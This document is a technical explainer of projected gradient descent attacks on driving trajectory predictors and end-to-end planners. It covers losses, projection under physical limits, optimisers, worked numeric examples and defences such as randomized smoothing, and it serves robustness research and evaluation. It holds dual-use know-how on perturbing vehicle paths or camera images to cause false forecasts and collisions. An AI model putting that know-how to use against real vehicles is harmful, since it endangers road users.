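# Projected gradient descent attacks on predicted driving trajectories: method, choice of loss and limits of the white-box assumption

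## Predicted trajectories and what it means to attack one

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a small change to a model's input that produces a large error in its output. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture, and now also apply it to the models that forecast and plan movement in automated vehicles. These models output a trajectory, which is a list of future positions, and an attacker tries to make those positions wrong. For example, the model may forecast that a car driving straight will move into the next lane, and the automated vehicle beside it may brake hard in response.

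### Waypoints, prediction models and planners

An automated vehicle's software usually works as a chain. Perception turns sensor data into a list of surrounding objects, prediction forecasts where those objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. The chain repeats at a fixed interval, so a new forecast soon replaces each old one.

Each position in a trajectory is a waypoint, a pair of coordinates at a fixed time step. Much of the research uses nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its cameras recorded 12 images a second and its lidar (a laser scanner) 20 scans a second. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that nuScenes trajectories have two positions per second because the makers kept one matched set of sensor data every half second. *On Adversarial Robustness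 of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses the common setting for this dataset, in which the model takes 4 past positions spanning a second and a half and predicts 12 waypoints covering the next six seconds. For one vehicle, that makes 8 input numbers, plus any other inputs such as a map or the positions of other traffic, and 24 output numbers.

Other datasets use different time spans. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, for example, provides one second of history and requires a prediction of the next eight seconds. Some models output several possible trajectories, each with a probability, because a car approaching a junction may turn either way. An experimenter then has to choose which one to treat as the prediction; Zhang and colleagues use the most probable.

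A prediction model uses the past positions of other road users to forecast where they will go. A planner outputs the path that the automated vehicle, called the ego vehicle, should follow. Some planners are hand-written programs that take the forecasts as input. Others are neural networks that turn camera images directly into waypoints, which is known as end-to-end driving. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, report that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end driving research, ahead of steering and throttle commands. A separate controller can follow a trajectory's waypoints, and other software can check them for collisions or for leaving the road.

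An attack that produces a false prediction does harm only if the planner acts on it, whereas a false plan is the path the controller will try to follow unless a safety check stops it.

### Measuring the error

Two numbers dominate the literature. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true waypoints. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last waypoint alone. If d₁, d₂, …, d_T are the distances at the T time steps, then

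ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T  and  FDE = d_T.

Suppose a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and two models each predict its next four waypoints. Each waypoint lists the forward distance and then the sideways distance, in metres.

| Time | True position | Prediction A | Prediction B | Error of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | (5, 0) | (5, 0.5) | (4.5, 0) | 0.5 m |
| 1.0 s | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (9, 0) | 1.0 m |
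| 1.5 s | (15, 0) | (15, 2) | (13, 0) | 2.0 m |
| 2.0 s | (20, 0) | (20, 3.5) | (16.5, 0) | 3.5 m |

Both predictions have an ADE of 7 / 4 = 1.75 m and an FDE of 3.5 m. FDE is twice ADE here because the error grows with time. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports both to separate average deviation from error that builds up towards the end.

Neither number measures direction, however. Prediction A puts the car almost a full lane to the side, while prediction B keeps it in its lane and has it slow down. For an automated vehicle in the next lane, A looks like a car cutting in and B matters little, but for one following close behind, B is the prediction that signals danger. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) warn in *AdvDO* that a large ADE does not necessarily mean a collision. Zhang and colleagues add four measures, for average deviation to the left,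 to the right, forwards and backwards. They treat half a lane width, about 1.85 m, as the average deviation beyond which real consequences become likely.

No model predicts perfectly, so an attack's effect is the rise in error over the clean prediction, the model's output on the unaltered input.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's knowledge

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but makes a model give a wrong output. The attacker changes only the input, not the model or its training. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to construct such inputs. They expressed the attacker's goal as a mathematical function of the input and followed its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change helps the attacker most. PGD is one of the methods that work this way. The attacker also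 fixes a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. A common budget for images is a change too faint for a person to notice, but for a vehicle's path, "small" has to mean that the vehicle still drives normally.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives formulas for two kinds of attack on classifiers, untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which seek a particular wrong label. A trajectory has no list of wrong labels, so an untargeted attack on one pushes the output away from a reference, in any direction. That reference may be the ground-truth trajectory (the path actually driven in the recording) or the clean prediction. A targeted attack pulls the output towards something the attacker has chosen, such as a specific false path or a behaviour like "moves left". Unlike flipping a label, success is a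 matter of degree, because a trajectory can be wrong by ten centimetres or by ten metres.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. *DTP-Attack* (2026) is a black-box attack on prediction models. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. An attacker can also compute a perturbation on their own model and use it against someone else's, hoping that it transfers.

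PGD needs the model's gradients, so in its plain form it is a white-box method. Few people outside the company that built a driving system would have that access, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the white-box assumptions "very strong" and black-box attacks the most practical kind. Researchers still make these assumptions to test against the worst case. Cao and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The principle is a sound reason for defenders to run white-box tests, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

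In traffic, the white-box assumption often covers more than knowledge of the model. Cao and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the past and future trajectories of every vehicle in the scene. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real attacker would have to forecast the surrounding traffic, compute the path and then drive it.

### Two entry points

Attacks reach these models by two routes, and they demand very different things of the attacker.

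One way to attack a prediction is to drive a car near the ego vehicle along a slightly altered path. The ego vehicle's sensors record that path, and its tracking software turns it into the coordinates that the prediction model receives as history. The attacker needs very precise control of the car but no access to the ego vehicle's computers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the computed path exactly, perhaps by having software drive the car. They also require speeds and accelerations that a real car could produce, and by default they shift each position by at most 1 metre. They use this limit because a car about 1.7 m wide has 1 m of room on either side in the middle of a lane about 3.7 m wide.

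The attacker alters only one vehicle's history, but this can also change the forecasts for other vehicles, because many prediction models account for how road users affect one another. Cao and colleagues give an example in which a third vehicle's predicted right turn becomes a left turn.

The other route is through the camera images that an end-to-end planner takes as input. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack in two forms. In the digital form, the attacker changes every pixel of a camera view by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. To do this, the attacker must intercept the camera feed and rewrite it before it reaches the driving software. Someone with that much access could presumably do cruder things, such as blanking the image, so the main advantage of faint pixel changes is that they are hard to detect.

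In the physical form, the attacker prints a patch and fixes it to a visible object, such as the back of another vehicle. The patch can have any colours because it need not be invisible, but it covers only part of the scene. The attack requires no break-in, but the patch has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. NIST notes the same difficulty for earlier physical attacks, such as black and white stickers on road signs. Bouzidi and colleagues simulate the physical patch by pasting it into recorded images and varying its position, size and rotation while they optimise it.

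The routes also differ in how many numbers an attacker can adjust. Four past positions contain 8, while a single nuScenes image, at 1,600 by 900 pixels with three colour values per pixel, contains about 4.3 million.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded data and its output does not affect later inputs. If the planned path leads into a wall, the next image still shows the road as the human driver saw it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists ADE and FDE among the typical measures for such tests, and notes that they cannot capture accumulating errors, interaction with other traffic or recovery from a mistake. In a closed-loop test, which requires a simulator or a real road, the vehicle follows the model's output and the next input depends on where it ends up. Some tests combine the two, such as *DriveE2E* (2025), where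 the ego vehicle moves freely through a simulated scene while all other vehicles replay recorded paths, so none of them will brake to avoid it.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree badly, even with no attacker involved. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) measured how far one planner's paths lay from the human driver's path in simulated nuScenes scenes. The median distance was 1.2 m in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in runs that the planner completed, so the runs that crashed scored better on displacement. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between ADE or FDE and closed-loop driving scores. In its own comparison, a composite open-loop score that also counts safety and progress ranked planners much as closed-loop tests did, with a rank correlation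 of 0.90, though over only eight methods.

Part of the explanation is that a planner can achieve a low displacement error by extrapolating the car's own motion, since over three seconds a car mostly continues what it was already doing. Fong and colleagues recount that a planner given only the ego vehicle's past and present motion outperformed even planners that used camera, lidar or map data on the nuScenes open-loop test. *LaWanle* (2026) still lists this among the known faults of the benchmark. It also complicates attack research. If a planner makes little use of its camera input, its output may barely change when an image is altered, and it would then appear robust in an open-loop test.

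### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can establish what an attack's objective rewards, and can sometimes rule attacks out. Yan and Yin describe randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common label. One can use how often that label occurs to compute a radius within which no perturbation will change the answer. Such guarantees are rare for driving models, and Guan and colleagues consider formal verification of end-to-end driving much less developed than testing. A radius measured in pixel values also would not translate directly into metres on the road.

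Experiments on recorded data can cover many real scenes with little effort and test every model on the same ones. A successful attack shows that the model is sensitive to that change, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and were then broken by stronger attacks. An open-loop experiment also doesn't show how the vehicle would have responded to the altered trajectory.

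Closed-loop simulation can show whether a forecast error leads to braking, leaving the road or a crash, and it gives the vehicle a chance to recover when the next forecast arrives. But its images and simulated drivers only approximate real ones. Trials with real vehicles avoid this problem, and can show whether a printed patch still works in daylight and in motion, or whether a person or a program can drive a computed path closely enough for the attack to work. However, they are hard for others to repeat under controlled conditions, and researchers cannot safely stage the same near-collision many times on a public road.

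## How projected gradient descent works on a trajectory

PGD grew out of a simpler attack on image classifiers that takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced that attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs a loss, which is a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel value in the image, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

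x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ε the perturbation budget. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this single step would be the worst possible perturbation, because each pixel would affect the loss separately and the step would move each one as far as the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the step is the worst possible perturbation for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. On handwritten 3s and 7s, it raised such a classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. To push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label instead, the attacker measures the loss against that label and subtracts the step, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

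A neural network's loss curves, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide a full step away. PGD therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If δ is the perturbation so far, the update that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

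Before the first update, the attacker picks a random δ within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different results. The term with α is a smaller FGSM step. The clip then reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε. This is a projection because the permitted changes form a box, and clipping moves δ to the nearest point in that box. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, so without the clip a pixel's change could have exceeded the budget. Implementations also clip each pixel to the range an image file can hold. The method is called "descent" by convention, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

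The extra steps make a large difference. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked a small robot car's object detector with FGSM and ten-step PGD at the same budget. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, fell from 0.73 to 0.38 under FGSM and to 0.22 under PGD.

### From a label to a distance

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the input crosses the decision boundary and the predicted label changes. The attacker usually gets there by raising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. A trajectory model outputs continuous coordinates and has no such boundary, so the attacker has to define the objective. *DTP-Attack* lists this among the difficulties of the field.

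The attacker replaces cross-entropy with a distance, such as the ADE, between the predicted waypoints and a reference. The choice of distance determines whether the attack makes a car appear to swerve, brake or drift. Using a distance also means that the attacker has to decide when to stop searching. Zhang and colleagues run up to 100 iterations and keep the best perturbation found, since a step can also weaken the attack. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, pull the prediction towards a target trajectory and stop early if the weighted average distance to it falls below 2 centimetres. The success rate of such an attack also depends on how many metres of error the experimenter counts as success.

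### The gradient and the model's Jacobian

Let f(x + δ) be the list of predicted coordinates and y the reference coordinates. For the squared distance between them, L = ‖f(x + δ) − y‖², the chain rule gives

∇L = 2 Jᵀ (f(x + δ) − y)

J is the model's Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is how far output coordinate i moves for each metre that input coordinate j moves. With 12 waypoints and 4 past positions, each with two coordinates, J has 24 rows and 8 columns. The bracket contains the current error of each output coordinate. Multiplying it by Jᵀ, which is J with rows and columns swapped, adds up each input coordinate's effects on all the outputs, weighted by the outputs' errors. An input coordinate therefore has a large gradient if moving it would push waypoints further in the direction they are already wrong.

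If the reference is the clean prediction and δ starts at zero, the bracket in this formula is zero, so the gradient is zero and the perturbation never changes. A random start avoids this problem. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) start from zero, but they measure distance from the ground-truth trajectory, which a prediction almost never matches exactly.

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the product with Jᵀ in one backward pass, without writing out the full Jacobian. This makes the attack practical on camera images, where the Jacobian would have millions of columns. Bouzidi and colleagues write the best small image perturbation as ε · sign(Jᵀv), where J is the Jacobian of the part of the planner that processes the image and v is the change in that part's output that most harms the trajectory. If the attacker alters a car's control actions instead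 of its positions, the chain rule adds one more Jacobian, for the equations that turn acceleration and curvature into a path.

A white-box attacker with full access to the model still cannot always compute this gradient, because some prediction models contain operations that have no derivative. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for building a second attack that uses only the model's outputs.

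### A worked example

The simplest prediction model assumes that a car keeps its current velocity. It takes the last two positions, x₋₁ and x₀, and repeats the step between them:

waypoint k = x₀ + k(x₀ − x₋₁)

In the direction along the road, moving x₀ forward by 1 metre moves waypoint k forward by k + 1 metres, and moving x₋₁ forward by 1 metre moves the waypoint back by k metres. The Jacobian's row for the 12th waypoint is therefore (13, −12).

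Suppose the attacker may move each position by at most 0.2 m, uses signed steps of 0.1 m, and wants the 12th waypoint as far as possible from the clean prediction. The random start moves both positions 0.05 m forward.

| Step | Change to x₀ | Change to x₋₁ | Shift of 12th waypoint | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.05 m | +0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 | +0.15 m | −0.05 m | 2.55 m | 1.45 m |
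| 2 | +0.20 m | −0.15 m | 4.40 m | 2.48 m |
| 3 | +0.20 m | −0.20 m | 5.00 m | 2.80 m |

At the start the error is 0.05 m, so the gradient is 2 × 0.05 × (13, −12) = (1.3, −1.2). Its first component is positive and its second is negative, so the attack moves x₀ forward and x₋₁ back. The second step would take x₀ to +0.25 m, but clipping returns it to +0.20 m. After the third step both positions are at their limits, and further steps change nothing. Waypoint k has moved by 0.2 + 0.4k metres, which is 5.0 m at the 12th waypoint and 2.8 m on average.

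Changes of 20 centimetres thus move the end of the forecast by about a car's length. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness of image classifiers to their number of inputs. If n inputs have an average sensitivity of m, a budget of ε can shift a linear output by ε × m × n. An image has a very large n, so tiny changes add up. Here n is only 2, but m is 12.5 because the model multiplies any error in the car's speed by the length of the forecast. The shift is therefore 0.2 × 12.5 × 2 = 5.0 m.

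Whether a car could drive the altered path depends on the time between positions. Three successive positions imply an acceleration of (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂) / Δt², where Δt is the time step. If x₋₂ is unchanged, the attack changes the acceleration by (0.2 + 0.4) / Δt². With positions every 0.5 seconds, as in nuScenes, the change is 2.4 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage. With positions every 0.1 seconds, it is 60 m/s², several times what a car can achieve by braking hard on a dry road.

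In real experiments too, limiting how far each position may move is not enough to keep a path drivable. Schumann and colleagues attacked a neural prediction model on driving-simulator data with a 0.1-second time step. When they altered positions directly, keeping each within 0.9 m of the original, the altered histories implied average accelerations above 30 m/s², compared with 0.5 m/s² in the original driving.

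### Keeping the perturbation within its limits

Attackers therefore add limits on speed, acceleration and sometimes the rate at which acceleration changes. Each limit involves several neighbouring positions, so the allowed set is no longer a box and clipping each coordinate separately no longer works. A true projection finds the point in the allowed set closest to the result of the gradient step. With these limits, finding that point means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

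As a shortcut, Zhang and colleagues multiply the whole perturbation by a single factor θ between 0 and 1, choosing the largest θ for which the altered path satisfies every limit. This is easy to compute because it only requires testing smaller and smaller versions of one perturbation. If the recorded path satisfies the limits, a valid θ always exists, because θ = 0 restores that path.

Rescaling all the changes by the same factor θ can leave part of the budget unused. In the second step of the worked example, the changes before projection are +0.25 m and −0.15 m, and only the first exceeds its limit. Clipping reduces the first change and leaves the second alone, which moves the 12th waypoint by 4.40 m. Rescaling needs θ = 0.8, which also cuts the second change to −0.12 m, and the waypoint moves by 4.04 m. After the third step, the waypoint has moved by 5.00 m with clipping and 4.36 m with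 rescaling.

Rescaling would slowly approach the result of a true projection if the steps were signed, but not if they were proportional to the gradient. Proportional steps keep adding changes in the ratio 13 to −12, and rescaling never alters that ratio, so the search settles at +0.20 m and −0.185 m, for a shift of 4.8 m. The shortfall is small here, but rescaling can also cancel the entire perturbation. If the recorded driver was already braking as hard as the limits permit, any perturbation that calls for slightly harder braking at that moment forces θ to 0, which removes every other change too. A true projection would remove only the excess braking.

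Tan and colleagues reduce the problem by giving each past position its own factor, so that one position that breaks a limit need not shrink the changes to the rest. If the only limit is a maximum distance from the recorded position, this is the same as true projection, because the nearest point of a circle lies on the line to its centre. They warn that their method may miss the nearest allowed point when the allowed set is non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two allowed points can pass outside it. The worked example shows that shrinking the whole perturbation by one factor can miss the nearest allowed point even in a box, which is convex.

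Schumann and colleagues combine two methods. They perturb control actions, and because each acceleration and each curvature has its own upper and lower limit, the allowed set is a box again and clipping is a true projection. To keep the resulting positions near the original path, they add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −ln(0.9 − d)

where d is the displacement in metres. The penalty is 0.1 at zero displacement, 4.6 at 0.89 m and infinite at 0.9 m. If a step would still jump over the limit, they halve it until it does not. The drawback is that the penalty acts before the limit as well as at it, so the search may settle slightly inside. In their attacks on ADE with only the observed path held close to the original at each time step, the largest displacement averaged 0.84 m.

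### Signed steps, raw gradients and Adam

Mądry and colleagues used signed steps because they make the step size easier to choose. Each step moves every pixel by exactly α, however steep the loss is. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an alternative to FGSM that uses the raw gradient. This method concentrates the change in the pixels that matter most and doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change.

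Signed steps suit images, where the budget limits each pixel separately and it doesn't matter if neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions. They suit paths less well because they move a coordinate that barely affects the forecast as far as one that dominates it. Each needless change to a position also uses up some of the acceleration that the limits permit. Raw gradients avoid this, but their step length depends on the scale of the loss, so steps are long where the loss is steep and tiny where it is flat. Schumann and colleagues use raw gradients with a step size that starts at 0.01 and shrinks by 1% per iteration, so by the hundredth iteration it is a little over a third of its original value.

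The third option is Adam, an optimiser normally used to train neural networks. It keeps a running average of recent gradients for each coordinate and divides it by their typical size. Its first step is nearly identical to a signed step. Later, a coordinate whose gradient keeps changing direction moves less, because the positive and negative values cancel in the average. Zhang and colleagues use Adam with a step size of 0.01 for up to 100 iterations. If the coordinates are in metres, a position whose gradient keeps pointing the same way can move about 1 m, the most their budget permits.

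Tan and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent on two prediction models, Grip++ and Trajectron++, each on two datasets. With at most ten iterations, Adam brought the prediction closer to the target trajectory in all four cases. For Grip++ on the Apolloscape dataset, for example, the remaining weighted distance was 0.33 m with Adam and 0.64 m with plain gradient descent. When they allowed 100 iterations, Adam finished at least 42% sooner. So comparing two attacks with different losses can be misleading if their optimisers also differ.

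### Models with several possible outputs

The formulas so far assume that the model predicts one trajectory per input. When a model predicts several, the attacker has to combine them into a single loss value before taking a gradient.

When a model lists several trajectories with probabilities, Zhang and colleagues use the most probable one. The gradient then indicates how to move that trajectory but not how to make a different one the most probable, although such a switch could change the forecast far more. When a switch does happen partway through the attack, the loss jumps.

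Other models draw random numbers, known as a latent code, and generate a different future for each draw. The gradient for the same perturbation therefore changes with each draw, and successive steps may move the perturbation in different directions. Schumann and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging the loss over 100 generated trajectories, which requires more computation. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a basic attack that generates several trajectories and is designed to push even the closest one away from the true trajectory. They argue that the random draws obscure the gradient, and replace the draw with the mean of its distribution. The same input then always produces the same output, and the gradient is stable. However, this optimises the perturbation against a single representative future, so it still needs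 testing on randomly generated ones.

The hardest case for a gradient method is a planner that scores a fixed list of candidate trajectories and outputs the one with the highest score. A small change to the image alters the scores but usually not the winner, so the output stays exactly the same until it jumps to another candidate. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Bouzidi and colleagues get around this with a softmax relaxation, which replaces the winner with a weighted average of all the candidates:

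τ̂ = Σ pᵥ τᵥ,  where pᵥ = exp(βℓᵥ) / Σⱼ exp(βℓⱼ)

Here τᵥ is candidate v, ℓᵥ is its score, and the weights pᵥ add up to 1. A higher score gives a larger weight. As β grows, the weighted average approaches the highest-scoring candidate.

A planner might have two candidate trajectories, one that goes straight with a score of 2 and one that ends 3 m to the left with a score of 1. It picks the straight one, and slightly raising the left candidate's score doesn't change that. With β = 1, the softmax weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted average ends 0.81 m to the left. Raising the left candidate's score moves this average by about 0.59 m per unit of score, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. In general, this sensitivity is β pᵥ (τᵥ − τ̂). It is largest for candidates that have a high weight and are far from the current average, which are the ones an attacker would want to promote.

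The choice of β is a compromise between the accuracy of the average and the size of the gradient. With β = 10, the average lies within a millimetre of the real output, but the sensitivity falls from 0.59 m to 0.0014 m. Signed steps can still use such a small gradient because they ignore its size, until β is so large that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A small β keeps the gradient large, but the average can be a path that the planner would never output, such as one running between two lanes. The attacker could improve the loss on that path without changing which trajectory the planner selects. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore use the relaxation only to compute gradients, and judge the attack by the trajectory that the unmodified planner selects.

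### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

Every perturbation that PGD returns lies within the allowed set, so the error it causes is certainly possible. The worst perturbation in the set causes at least that much error, and perhaps much more:

L(δ found) ≤ max L(δ) over all allowed δ

PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. If it pushes a forecast 6 m off course, the worst case is at least 6 m. A shift of only 10 cm is little evidence that the model is robust, because another perturbation within the same limits could cause a much larger error.

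Projected gradient descent can stop at a local maximum even with the constant-velocity model. Suppose the clean prediction puts the 12th waypoint 0.5 m too far forward, and the attacker maximises the distance from the ground truth. Pushing the forecast forward by the full 5.0 m gives an error of 5.5 m, while pushing it back gives 4.5 m. If the random start moves x₀ back by 0.1 m and leaves x₋₁ alone, the waypoint begins 0.8 m short of the truth. The gradient steps then move it further back, and the run ends with an error of 4.5 m. Every small allowed change from there reduces the error, so the attacker has no sign that a better perturbation exists. Rerunning the attack from other starting points would soon find it, but a neural network can have far more local maxima.

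Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters for image classifiers by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conclude that other gradient-based methods are unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they accept that isolated higher maxima may exist. This is good evidence for classifiers with a box-shaped budget, but weaker evidence for trajectory attacks, where linked limits, rescaling and random outputs all make the search harder.

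Their results also show how much measured robustness depends on the number of steps and restarts in the attack. They trained a digit classifier to resist PGD, then attacked it with the same perturbation budget each time. Its accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from a single start, 90.4% against 40 steps with 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

The gap can be much wider in driving. When Bouzidi and colleagues attacked one planner with a fixed pixel budget, the share of scenes in which its path led to a collision rose from 32% after 5 steps to 61% after 50. Stopping at 5 steps would have missed almost half of the collisions found with 50. Their main experiments use 20 steps, so those results probably understate the worst case too.

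An attack can also fail because the gradient is uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. Small changes to the input may leave the output unchanged, as with a planner that picks from a list, or random sampling may add enough noise to hide the useful direction. Sometimes the attack fails because no allowed perturbation works. When Tan and colleagues tried to make a model forecast a much faster car than the one in the recording, the prediction fell well short of the target. They attribute this to tight physical limits, but we can't tell from a failed run alone whether the cause was those limits or a weak search.

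Showing that a model is robust requires an upper bound on the effect of an attack, which searching for attacks cannot supply. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) adapt a smoothing technique for classifiers to prediction models. They add random noise to the past positions or control actions 20 times and average the resulting forecasts. They cite a theorem under which the averaged output stays, with high probability, inside a computable region for every sufficiently small perturbation.

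In their tests on recorded German roundabouts, one version of this smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s ADE under attack from 5.0 m to 1.4 m when the attack could move past positions by at most 0.25 m. The smoothing also raised its ADE on unaltered inputs from 0.12 m to 0.34 m. They measured the errors under attack with PGD, so 1.4 m is a lower bound that a stronger search might exceed.

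## What each attack loss rewards

Two attacks with the same budget and optimiser can produce very different false trajectories if their losses differ. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at a steady speed, which the model slightly underestimates, and the attacker can make the model produce either output A or output B. Each waypoint below gives the forward distance and then the distance to the left, in metres.

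| | First waypoint | Second waypoint | Third waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (30, 0) |
| Clean prediction | (9, 0) | (18, 0) | (27, 0) |
| Output A | (8, 0) | (16, 0) | (24, 0) |
| Output B | (9, 1) | (18, 2) | (27, 4) |

In output A the car stays in its lane and goes slower. In output B it ends 4 m to the left, in the next lane.

The next table scores these outputs by measures that attackers use. The last row uses a target trajectory in which the car changes lanes at its true speed, passing through (10, 1), (20, 2.5) and (30, 3.7).

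| Quantity, in metres | Clean prediction | Output A | Output B | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the truth (ADE) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.08 | A |
| Last distance from the truth (FDE) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | A |
| Average deviation to the left | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | B |
| Average deviation to the rear | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | A |
| Average distance from the clean prediction | 0 | 2.0 | 2.33 | B |
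| Average distance from the target (lower is better) | 3.13 | 4.67 | 2.03 | B |

An attacker who maximises ADE would therefore pick the output that leaves the neighbouring lane empty.

### Distance from the ground truth

Let p_t be the predicted waypoint at time step t under attack, y_t the true position and T the number of waypoints. The attacker maximises one of these:

L_ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p_t − y_t‖  or  L_FDE = ‖p_T − y_T‖

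Cao and colleagues use the first loss. At each waypoint, its gradient has a fixed length and points directly away from the true position. In the example, every error in the clean prediction points backwards, so the gradient at that prediction has no sideways component and the search moves towards output A.

In the constant-velocity model, sideways outputs depend only on sideways inputs, so a search that starts from zero would never leave the lane. A random start adds a small sideways error, which grows slowly with raw gradients and quickly with signed steps, because signed steps ignore how small the sideways part of the gradient is.

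The model's ordinary error also distorts the score. Output B moved the forecast by 2.33 m on average, but ADE rose by 1.08 m, from 2.0 to 3.08, because the forecast moved at right angles to the ordinary error. Output A moved the forecast by 2.0 m and ADE rose by the same amount. The rise in ADE cannot exceed the average distance moved, and equals it only if every waypoint moves straight away from the truth. Subtracting the clean ADE removes the ordinary error from the total, but the attack has still pushed the forecast in the direction of that error.

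A model's error can be large even without an attack. On motorway recordings from the NGSIM dataset, the ADE of Grip++ was 7.29 m before Zhang and colleagues attacked it and 9.24 m under attack.

Experiments take the ground truth from the rest of the recording, but during an attack on the road, the vehicle has not driven that trajectory yet. An attacker who drives the adversarial vehicle can instead use the path they intend to drive, if they can keep to it in traffic. An attacker who alters camera images has no such substitute, because the reference in the dataset is what a human driver did when the data was recorded.

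Even in an experiment, the recorded future may stop being a valid reference once the attacker has changed the past. Schumann and colleagues give the example of a driver who plans to turn left across the ego vehicle's path and wants the model to predict something else. The altered approach may leave the car unable to make the turn. A forecast without a left turn is then correct, yet ADE counts it as a large error. They conclude that such a comparison is not a meaningful measure of robustness, so they alter the future path along with the past one to keep the two consistent. The objection matters less for changes of a few centimetres, because the car could usually still follow the recorded path.

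### Weighting the waypoints

The gradient of FDE depends only on the last waypoint. In the constant-velocity model, moving the latest observed position forward by 1 m shifts the 12th waypoint by 13 m but shifts all 12 waypoints by an average of only 7.5 m, so the gradient of FDE is about 1.7 times as large as that of ADE. Schumann and colleagues likewise note that, in neural models, averaging dilutes the last error with smaller, earlier ones.

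In all four comparisons on control actions, maximising FDE raised ADE more than maximising ADE itself did. Both attacks had the same set of allowed paths, so the ADE attack missed perturbations with a higher ADE. This may be because the FDE loss has larger gradients. The attacks use raw gradients, so a larger gradient means longer steps and also outweighs more of the penalty for straying from the original path. Signed steps would remove the difference in step length, but the larger gradient would still outweigh more of the penalty.

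The drawback of FDE is that it measures error only at the final waypoint. A forecast can be almost right for several seconds and then end in the wrong lane, but the ego vehicle will have replaced that forecast many times before the final waypoint is reached.

Squaring each distance also shifts the weight, but towards the largest errors rather than the latest. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the error, while the gradient of an unsquared distance has the same length at every waypoint. Suppose one forecast is 3 m off at each of three waypoints, and another is exact at the first two and 8 m off at the third. The first has the higher average distance (3.0 m against 2.67 m), but the second has the higher average squared distance (21.3 against 9). Squaring does not change the ranking of A and B. Their average squared distances are 18.7 and 11.7 against the truth, and 4.7 and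 7.0 against the clean prediction.

When the attacker minimises a distance to a target, squaring has the opposite effect and makes the remaining errors more even, because the search closes the widest gaps first. The gradient also shrinks near the target, which lets the search settle. With unsquared distances the gradient does not shrink, and steps of a fixed length will overshoot the target and come back.

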